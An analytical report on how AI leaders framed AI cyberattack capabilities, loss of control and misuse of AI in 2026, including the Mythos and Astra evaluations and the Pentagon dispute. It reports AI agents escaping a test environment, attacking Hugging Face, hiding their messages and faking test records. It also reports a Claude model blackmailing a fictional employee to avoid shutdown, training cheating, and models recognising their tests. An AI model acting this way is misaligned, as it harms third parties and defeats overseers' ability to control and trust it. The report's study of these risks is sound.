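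Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted the reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Other developers asked whether it was hype and recalled GPT-2, an earlier model that its maker had also withheld over safety concerns, according to InfoQ (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often it raised false alarms, and that restricting the model stopped independent experts from checking the claims.

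The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government organization that tests AI models, got access to Mythos and had it attempt tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden information. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. But the network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them.

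In May, a newer version of Mythos finished the same network in six of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares models by the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, measured in the time an expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

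### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw in software from writing code that exploits it, two skills that Anthropic had advertised together.

Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. Epoch combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. Some people who saw no gap had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos.

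The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, rated Mythos on par with elite security researchers.

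Epoch's findings partly answer Khlaaf. They support Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws, but it is unclear whether there was also a leap in finding them, because nobody has compared models on the same budget. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI companies, described the same generation of models as remaining "on trend", a less dramatic assessment than Epoch's.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

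Before Mythos existed, OpenAI already expected its models to reach the High level for cybersecurity. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that a model would do so "in the near future". According to CISO Marketplace (2026), Altman wrote on X on January 23, 2026, three days before Amodei published his essay, that it would happen "soon".

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a precaution and added monitoring and restrictions on advanced uses.

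On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

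The February rating was a precaution taken under uncertainty, but the September rating was based on further tests. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). This is useful outside evidence, though OpenAI set the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it.

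### How the five leaders talked about it

Amodei's language changed the most. In June, he wrote that Mythos proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of global strategic importance. He now treated cyberattacks both as a danger in themselves and as evidence that AI companies' other warnings, about biology and loss of control, should be taken seriously.

Altman had already warned bankers about cyberattacks in 2025, so making them a leading warning would have been a smaller change for him. In 2026 he emphasized them less, even as OpenAI's risk ratings became more alarming. His Security Council speech left misuse out of the main dangers only three weeks after OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

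Hassabis's warnings became more urgent without a change in his basic view. According to Rai, he said in October that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments did not improve their security.

Zuckerberg was the least worried, because he expected people to fix the vulnerabilities once everyone had superintelligent hacking skills. Musk said the least about cyberattacks by people. When he proposed in September that companies test one another's models, the dangers he mentioned were biological weapons, nuclear weapons and deliberate deception, according to Rai.

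In August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. They warned that organizations might have only months to strengthen their defenses and pointed to hospitals and public institutions that still rely on outdated software. They asked AI developers to secure their models and provide responsible access to them. Most of their other requests were for at-risk organizations to take steps such as replacing old systems and hiring security staff.

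### Warning or advertisement?

Altman made the best-known accusation in April, when he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" to sell Mythos. He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you choose them as customers (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, but his main complaint was that fear helps a company argue that only it can be trusted with AI. He suggested that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases (Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026).

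Warnings about cyberattacks can serve a company's commercial interests. Customers who hear that a model can break into almost anything also learn that it is very good at programming. When Anthropic published its espionage report, it said it kept releasing such models because the same abilities are crucial for defense, and it advised security teams to try AI. Anthropic sells AI, so it gains from that advice. Restricting access to a model also lets a company choose prestigious partners and makes the company's claims hard to check.

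But the $100 million seems to be credits that Anthropic offered its partners, not a price it charged them. The credits can win customers later, but they also use Anthropic's computing power. Altman also weakened his case in September, when OpenAI announced that it would limit Astra's most powerful cyber functions. He had made frightening comparisons himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that he once likened building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project.

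After the espionage report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people were scaring everyone "with dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta had released many open models, so it had an interest in the argument, just as Altman did. The independent researchers who complained about missing evidence had less to gain, so their criticism is more persuasive.

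The best evidence that the warnings were not purely marketing is that AISI, which sells no models, found large gains in its own tests. OpenAI also accepted some setbacks. It slowed work on Astra and warned customers that its safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It paused new model training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reports, though one reason was that its own agents had intruded into Hugging Face. These setbacks were modest, and less than four weeks after the first warning about Astra came the announcement that a version for general use was coming soon.

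Skeptics can also point out that OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely and no cyber catastrophe had followed by June. This is fair reason to doubt that Mythos would have caused one immediately. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws and victims of espionage may not notice an intrusion for months. Companies may announce these abilities so dramatically for marketing reasons, but marketing cannot explain the test results.

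### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders may be able to keep up, as Amodei hopes, because they can search their own software before anyone attacks it, with full access to the code, and can run many searches at once. Once they repair a flaw, attackers cannot use it. Mythos found almost nothing left to repair in curl, which supports this. AISI's staff spent two weeks using frontier models to check a test copy of their research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users (AISI).

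The argument that attackers benefit more than defenders is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Mythos also improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, a skill that is more useful to attackers, although it helps defenders tell real dangers from false alarms.

Defenders may not have much of a head start either. Open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months, and users can easily get around their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held for Mythos, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will match a jump as large as Mythos's.

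Counts of newly discovered flaws cannot settle the argument, because they rise both when defenders do well and when attackers have more to exploit. A better measure is how long each organization is exposed, from the first working attack on a flaw until the organization installs the repair. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital needs 40 days to repair it, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital's to 20, the hospital repairs the flaw twice as fast but is exposed for 19 days.

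Researchers would need to collect these times separately for large technology companies, hospitals and small firms, along with the number of successful intrusions and the resulting losses. An average could hide large differences, since Project Glasswing's partners can repair their software quickly, while a hospital with old equipment may not be able to repair it at all. Zuckerberg's argument that widespread hacking skill makes everyone safer depends on how well such hospitals can protect themselves.

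Tests of models would also have to include defenders who respond to attacks. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks, which would show whether models that defeat an unguarded network can also defeat a guarded one.

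## Whether AI itself could escape control

In most of the cyberattacks that company leaders warn about, a person chooses the target, but loss of control doesn't require such a person. All five leaders accept that AI systems might one day act against their operators' wishes in a way nobody can stop, but they disagree about how likely this is. They also describe it in such different terms that listeners may not realize they mean the same danger.

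### Names for the danger

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the dangers of AI escaping control "autonomy risks". The phrase describes AI acting by itself, but not what could happen to people as a result. Well into the chapter on these risks, he imagines models that exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because they conclude that they are in a video game and must defeat all the other players. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, objected that people who skim the essay may not realize what is at stake. He thinks a substantial chance that AI will kill most people "should be jarring".

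By September Amodei was writing about "losing control of AI systems", which is plainer but still doesn't mention deaths. His main example that month was a takeover of the internet, and he measured the harm in dollars. Hassabis has used the mildest words, saying more independent systems might do "things that maybe we didn't intend", which could mean anything from a minor error to a war. Musk is the bluntest of the five, since he gives odds for the end of humanity.

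NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, wrote on September 9 that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill humans and how likely that was, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then said there was "some chance that things will go wrong" but that it was "not all that high". Cooper had asked about deaths, but "things will go wrong" would also cover accidents in which nobody dies.

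The usual phrase, "loss of control", also leaves out cases where people give up control willingly. In November Axios reported a common belief inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The evidence included a product vision slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios follow-up. Amodei replied that Axios had confused letting AI govern people, which he opposes, with giving AI more freedom to drive a car or design a cancer drug, which he thinks would often be desirable and save many lives. The distinction is reasonable, but the accidental takeover that Altman fears would happen through many small decisions that each looked like handing over a task.

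### Amodei's argument from unpredictable behavior

Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. According to that argument, developers train a model to pursue a wide variety of goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Power helps with almost all of them, so the model either learns to seek power or works out, for each new task, that it needs more. It then does the same in the real world. Once it is capable enough, it takes control from people and may destroy them as a side effect.

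Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. He says models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from the text used early in training, that later training mostly selects among those characters, and that models don't pursue one narrow goal at any cost. He also complained that some warnings about AI had become "quasi-religious", meaning that some people borrowed the language of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

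But he accepts a weaker argument, that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave and that some of its strange behavior will be coherent, persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, such flaws could harm individuals first and eventually humanity as a whole. This argument does not depend on knowing in advance which flaw will cause the harm.

Part of his evidence comes from his own company's experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the switch. In another experiment, Claude cheated during training after researchers told it not to, apparently decided it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because that would help researchers find faults in the training tasks. This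 example supports both sides, because the remedy was simple but researchers found it only after they had seen the problem.

Amodei also argues that existing checks are not enough. Companies test models before release, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of its tests as tests. Another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. He also does not trust many AI systems to keep one another in check, which is the core of Zuckerberg's plan. Companies use similar training methods and may build their systems from a small number of underlying models, so the systems could all fail in the same way at once.

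### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agrees with the essay's main message that AI is extremely dangerous and that humanity may not manage it well, but he disagrees about the odds. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%.

Greenblatt's main reason is that Amodei's evidence comes from systems that people can still understand. If AI automates AI research, developers might quickly get systems far beyond human ability. People might be unable to explain what such a system was doing even after a long investigation, so they couldn't reliably correct it. Greenblatt also expects these systems to be much better at pursuing long-term goals, which would make Amodei's picture of many humanlike characters a poor guide. He thinks today's methods would probably fail on them, and that the main hope is for AI to improve safety research quickly enough along the way.

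Greenblatt also accuses Amodei of choosing weak opponents. Some people do make sensational claims about AI, but a high estimate of the risk doesn't depend on their arguments. Greenblatt wanted Amodei to answer members of Anthropic's own alignment team who think the danger is much greater than he does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, makes a related objection. He says he and others described an AI with one goal only because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted a hundred simple things would use up the world's resources just as thoroughly.

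Greenblatt's 40% estimate covers any takeover in which AI systems gain power or resources in ways that people would reasonably call illegitimate. Many people would survive some of these takeovers, so it is not an estimate of extinction. It also doesn't depend on AI arriving very soon. When he wrote his reply, he gave Amodei's "powerful AI" about a 25% chance of arriving within three years and about 50% within eight.

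Amodei has evidence from experiments, but on much weaker systems than the ones that worry Greenblatt. Greenblatt's argument is about those stronger systems, which nobody can test yet. They disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's models will keep working after a large jump in ability. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger on this point, because Amodei himself expects that jump to be fast.

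Amodei moved somewhat closer to him in September, arguing that more capable agents with the same misalignment as OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. But Amodei still doesn't give odds for a takeover. In the CNN interview he said he used to quote a single probability because it was easy to express, but now found it more useful to describe a right path, where the chance of disaster is very low, and a wrong one, where it could be higher than 10%. He said this two months before Anthropic listed its shares, so the listing is unlikely to be the whole reason he stopped giving a figure.

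Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there would be about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if companies built AI as fast as they could. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate doesn't cover whether the AI would try to do so.

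The overall risk is the average of the risks on the two paths, weighted by how likely people are to take each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% if companies are careful and 50% if they rush, and that the two are equally likely. The overall risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%. Amodei and Christiano could therefore agree about the overall odds even though one sounds hopeful and the other alarmed.

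They may still disagree about the careful path. In November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's essay doesn't explain why careful training would work on systems far more capable than people.

### Agents that left their tests

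The best-documented loss of control so far happened at OpenAI. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents taking one of the company's hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*.

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR's investigation. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some put their own scores at risk because their experiments might help the group. Others looked for ways to alter their test records and managed to fake some entries. OpenAI's own investigators found that the agents delegated work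 and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

There were other cases. Researchers reported in September that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. They used more than 3,700 identities. Reuters then reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least 10 more websites without permission. It also reported an attack in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers.

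After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own security tests and announced on July 30 that three models had reached the real systems of three organizations. Each case involved a single copy of a model, with no coordination between agents, according to AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026). Meta also disclosed an autonomous cyberattack by its own AI in 2026, ABC News reported.

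Three cases in 140,000 tests is about one in 47,000, but in most of those tests the model probably had no way to reach the internet, so it could not have attacked anyone. A better measure would be how often a model attacked a real organization in tests where it could reach the internet. In OpenAI's case, about 58% of the agents took part, but they influenced one another, so this is closer to one group decision than to 700 separate ones.

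### Misalignment or misconfiguration

OpenAI called the wiki episode an example of misalignment and said the public deserved to know more about such cases. Anthropic blamed misconfiguration, meaning people had set up the tests wrongly, and said the models believed they were still in an exercise. In a letter to Congress, it described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company.

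The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong setting explains how a model reached the internet and misalignment may explain what it did there. If Anthropic is right about what its models believed, its cases fit Google DeepMind's category of mistakes, in which a system does harm without realizing it. That would be less alarming than deliberate disobedience, but an agent that can't tell a real company from a practice target is still dangerous. The behavior of OpenAI's agents is harder to explain as a mistake, because they hid their communications and faked records.

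Amodei's September essay treated the Hugging Face attack as misalignment and Anthropic's own incidents as similar but less severe. That fits poorly with his company's letter, because if the incidents were similar, a wrong setting can't be the whole explanation.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. They still see cause for concern, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They are right to be wary of words like "devoted", which Amodei used to describe the swarm. But an agent that breaks its instructions and conceals it is a loss-of-control problem whether or not it has desires.

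Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the hacks made the danger real whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or negligence. But the cause matters for the remedy. Better isolation and monitoring would prevent most failures caused by negligence. They could also contain a misaligned model during a test, but the model would still be misaligned when the company released it.

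Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. These differences are large, so the incidents support Amodei's weaker argument much better than the claim that training inevitably produces a desire for power.

### The forecast about the internet

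On September 12 Amodei wrote that a swarm like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. He called this a worry and did not predict that such an attack would happen.

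Amodei extrapolated from one attack and from the speed at which AI was improving. He didn't say what a takeover would involve or how he arrived at his figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, had concluded earlier in 2026 that systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at the necessary level. That conclusion predates the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't refute Amodei, but it does show how much AI would have to improve in a short time for systems to escape control.

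Security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the risk of AI agents taking over the internet. Numa Dhamani of the mobile security company iVerify called a takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices for almost nothing, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. If a company hosts the model, it can cut the agents off. Nobody can do that with an open model, but the attacker still has to pay for the computing.

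Lee's objection is the strongest, and it applies to the case Amodei started from, since OpenAI could withdraw the model its agents ran on. It would weaken if agents learned to steal enough computing power to run themselves. Sabin also notes that the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off. Their behavior is therefore a poor guide to products on sale, but it is reasonable evidence of what can go wrong inside a laboratory, where companies run their newest models before release.

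Other specialists thought Amodei was right to worry. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to break into only a few widely used software providers. His argument supports Amodei's damage figure but not Amodei's claim about the entire internet, since agents could do enormous harm by disabling a few cloud computing or payment providers without attacking most of the internet.

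### Whether the warnings grew stronger

Amodei and Altman both began listing loss of control first among AI dangers after July. Hassabis spoke about it more urgently, while Musk did not change his estimate of the odds.

OpenAI and Anthropic also acted on it. OpenAI suspended training of its largest planned model and locked away the weights of the model responsible for the attack, SMARTmania reports. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, but moving staff away from building better models is a real sacrifice.

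Amodei was reacting to recursive self-improvement as well as to the attack. Coxon's post, which received more than 150 million views, also appeared three days before Amodei's essay and made it easier for an executive to talk about the worst outcomes. If Coxon is right that executives had softened their language in public, some of the change may be in what they were willing to say rather than in what they believed.

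### Evidence that would change the odds

Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents by repeating the tests with the same wrong settings in a closed copy of the internet. They would clearly tell some of the models that the targets were real organizations. If those models stopped, confusion was the main cause. If they kept attacking or hid what they were doing, misalignment would be the better explanation.

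The disagreement between Amodei and Greenblatt would take longer to settle. Evidence on whether remedies last would help, such as whether the instruction that fixed Claude's behavior after cheating also works unchanged on later models. Amodei's view would be supported if the same methods worked for several generations of models, as confirmed by tests the models did not recognize as tests. If models instead learned to hide cheating after each new remedy, that would support Greenblatt and Christiano. Even good results would be weak evidence about systems far beyond human ability, because people might no longer be able to tell whether a remedy had worked.

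If September 2027 passes without incident, that would be weak evidence against Amodei's internet forecast, because he made a claim about what agents could do, and companies might have slowed down because of warnings like his. A more informative test would be to release agents onto large simulated networks with active defenders, cut off their access to outside computing power, and measure how long they last and how far they spread. If defenders regularly removed them within hours, Lee's objection would hold. If agents kept themselves running for weeks on stolen computers, Amodei's worry would be much harder to dismiss, even if they had taken over only a small part of the network.

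## Who is named as the danger: criminals, rival states or the companies

Except when they warn about loss of control, the five leaders mostly blame people, though they don't all blame the same ones. Whom they blame matters for policy, because a government that fears terrorists will want to restrict access to AI, while one that fears AI companies will want to inspect them.

The table gives one dated example of each leader blaming each kind of culprit. "No clear example" is weak evidence that a leader has never blamed that culprit, because Musk and Hassabis speak mostly in interviews and nobody has searched all of those interviews for this purpose.

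| Who is blamed | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis | Zuckerberg | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and lone attackers | Jan. 2026: disturbed loners with bioweapons | July 2025: fraudsters who imitate voices | 2025: individuals who turn AI to harm | Aug. 2026: criminals, whom defenders must outmatch | No clear example |
| Rival states | Jan. 2026: the Chinese Communist Party | July 2025: an enemy who gets superintelligence first | 2025: "rogue nations" | Aug. 2026: China, as a competitor | No clear example |
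| Their own government | Feb. 2026: the Pentagon's demands | No clear example | No clear example | Aug. 2026: tyranny by governments in general | No clear example |
| Other AI companies | Jan. 2026: irresponsible companies that fight regulation | Sept. 2026: any company that imposes its worldview | July 2026: makers of open-source models | Aug. 2026: laboratories that keep their best models | Apr. 2023: companies that teach AI to lie |
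| Their own company | Sept. 2026: security incidents at Anthropic | July 2025: himself, if he let AI run OpenAI | Jan. 2026: slower hiring of beginners | Aug. 2026: himself, as sole decision-maker | June 2025: a Grok answer he called a "major fail" |
| The machine itself | Sept. 2026: a swarm that takes over the internet | Sept. 2026: AI too fast for people to follow | Oct. 2026: agents behind recent hacks | Aug. 2026: a self-improving system that outmatches everyone | Sept. 2026: AI that orders a nuclear launch |

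The row on their own governments has the fewest entries, and only Amodei's concerns a particular government's actions. The row on their own companies is full, but some entries are weak because Altman was describing a hypothetical future and Musk was complaining that Grok had given a politically wrong answer, not that it was dangerous.

### Amodei's ranking of those who might seize power

Amodei gives the most detailed account of who might misuse AI to dominate others. In January, Amodei judged these actors by their access to AI, the political power they already have and their history of repression. He ranked four groups "in order of severity":

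1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI. Its government is autocratic, already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs, and has "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled dictatorship.
2. **Democracies with advanced AI.** They need strong AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but their leaders could turn it on their own citizens.
3. **Non-democratic countries with large datacenters.** Most of them cannot develop frontier models. They could, however, seize datacenters that foreign companies built on their territory and run existing models there.
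4. **AI companies.** They have the models, the computing power and the expertise, and some of them talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day.

China heads the list because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. The United States would come first if the ranking were based only on access to AI. Amodei wrote that he had no ill will toward China and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from their government's AI.

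Amodei ranks democracies as a greater danger than most dictatorships because drone armies would remove a protection against repression. A repressive government has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse, but a drone army needs very few people. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack it. He would therefore allow every defensive use of AI except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

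Amodei also considers whether rival powers with equally strong AI would keep one another in check, much as Zuckerberg hopes. He argues that each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This is a good objection to relying on a balance between governments. Zuckerberg's plan would give citizens AI too, so the objection is weaker against it if the government could not take that AI away.

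Amodei admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. He ranked them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, which means it would be illegal for them to build much of what a would-be dictator needs. But he said a company could still, for example, brainwash its huge consumer audience. That example fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better than Anthropic, which depends more on business customers.

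In June, Amodei weakened his reason for ranking companies last. He wrote that companies have sometimes become powerful enough to capture the state or act like one, citing America's Gilded Age in the late 19th century and Britain's East India Company. A company that can capture a government doesn't need legitimacy or infrastructure of its own. He concluded that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and that each needed checks on its power. For companies, these included regulation and more separation of power inside them, as with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

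### How the five speak of China and of their rivals

Amodei fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI. In June he compared a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to US Marines of the Second World War fighting medieval swordsmen. He also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is the company's own figure, but few of the leaders' warnings about what people might do with AI have cost their companies a comparable amount.

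The other leaders talk about China differently. Zuckerberg treats it mainly as a competitor that would gain if American companies slowed down. Hassabis describes it as the rival in a race between countries that makes AI harder to keep safe. Musk has suggested that China might join a scheme in which companies test one another's models. Altman told bankers in 2025 that he feared an enemy of the United States might get superintelligence first, but he named no country when he warned the Security Council about concentrated power.

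These descriptions lead to different policies. A government that accepts Amodei's account will try to deny China advanced chips, while one that accepts Zuckerberg's will avoid delaying American releases, and Musk's suggestion requires Chinese cooperation. But in June Amodei also wanted democracies to form a coalition that other countries could join if they met its standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

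When the leaders blame other AI companies, they usually fault them for lacking something the speaker's own company offers. Zuckerberg warns about labs that keep their best models for themselves, Altman about people who trust only themselves with AI, Musk about companies that teach AI to lie, and Amodei about those that lobby against binding rules.

Warnings that fit this pattern may still be true, since a person who believes that secrecy is dangerous may well found or run a company that avoids it. But a warning about rivals is also a comparison of products, so outsiders should judge it by evidence about the rival's conduct. Hassabis fits the pattern less well. He worries about open-source models, but he has also said that the big laboratories' future models will be dangerous, which includes Google's.

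### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic for "unrestricted use" of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused, and Amodei answered on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported most military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but refused to allow two others.

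The first was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered details into a full picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but his main objection was that today's AI was too unreliable for them. He said he had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable and that the department had not accepted.

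Fox News quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two exceptions would have restricted it little. But accepting them would have let a supplier rule out lawful military uses, and the next supplier might rule out more. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

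Parnell's answer that mass surveillance is illegal also leaves open whether the government could do something very similar within the law, because Amodei's example was data that the government can already buy legally.

### The blacklisting

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of putting Silicon Valley ideology above American lives (Republic World, *Dario Amodei-Led Anthropic AI Says It Will Challenge Pentagon in Court*).

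The designation exists to keep out suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security, a research group, said the government had used it against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and called its use against Anthropic "retribution". He also said that the United States attacked Iran within 24 hours, with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and Trump's 'Messy Public Breakup' Will Harm Both* (2026). It was hard to see how the same product could be both a security risk and essential to a war. Amodei had already complained of a similar contradiction, because the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense, to make Anthropic remove its safeguards.

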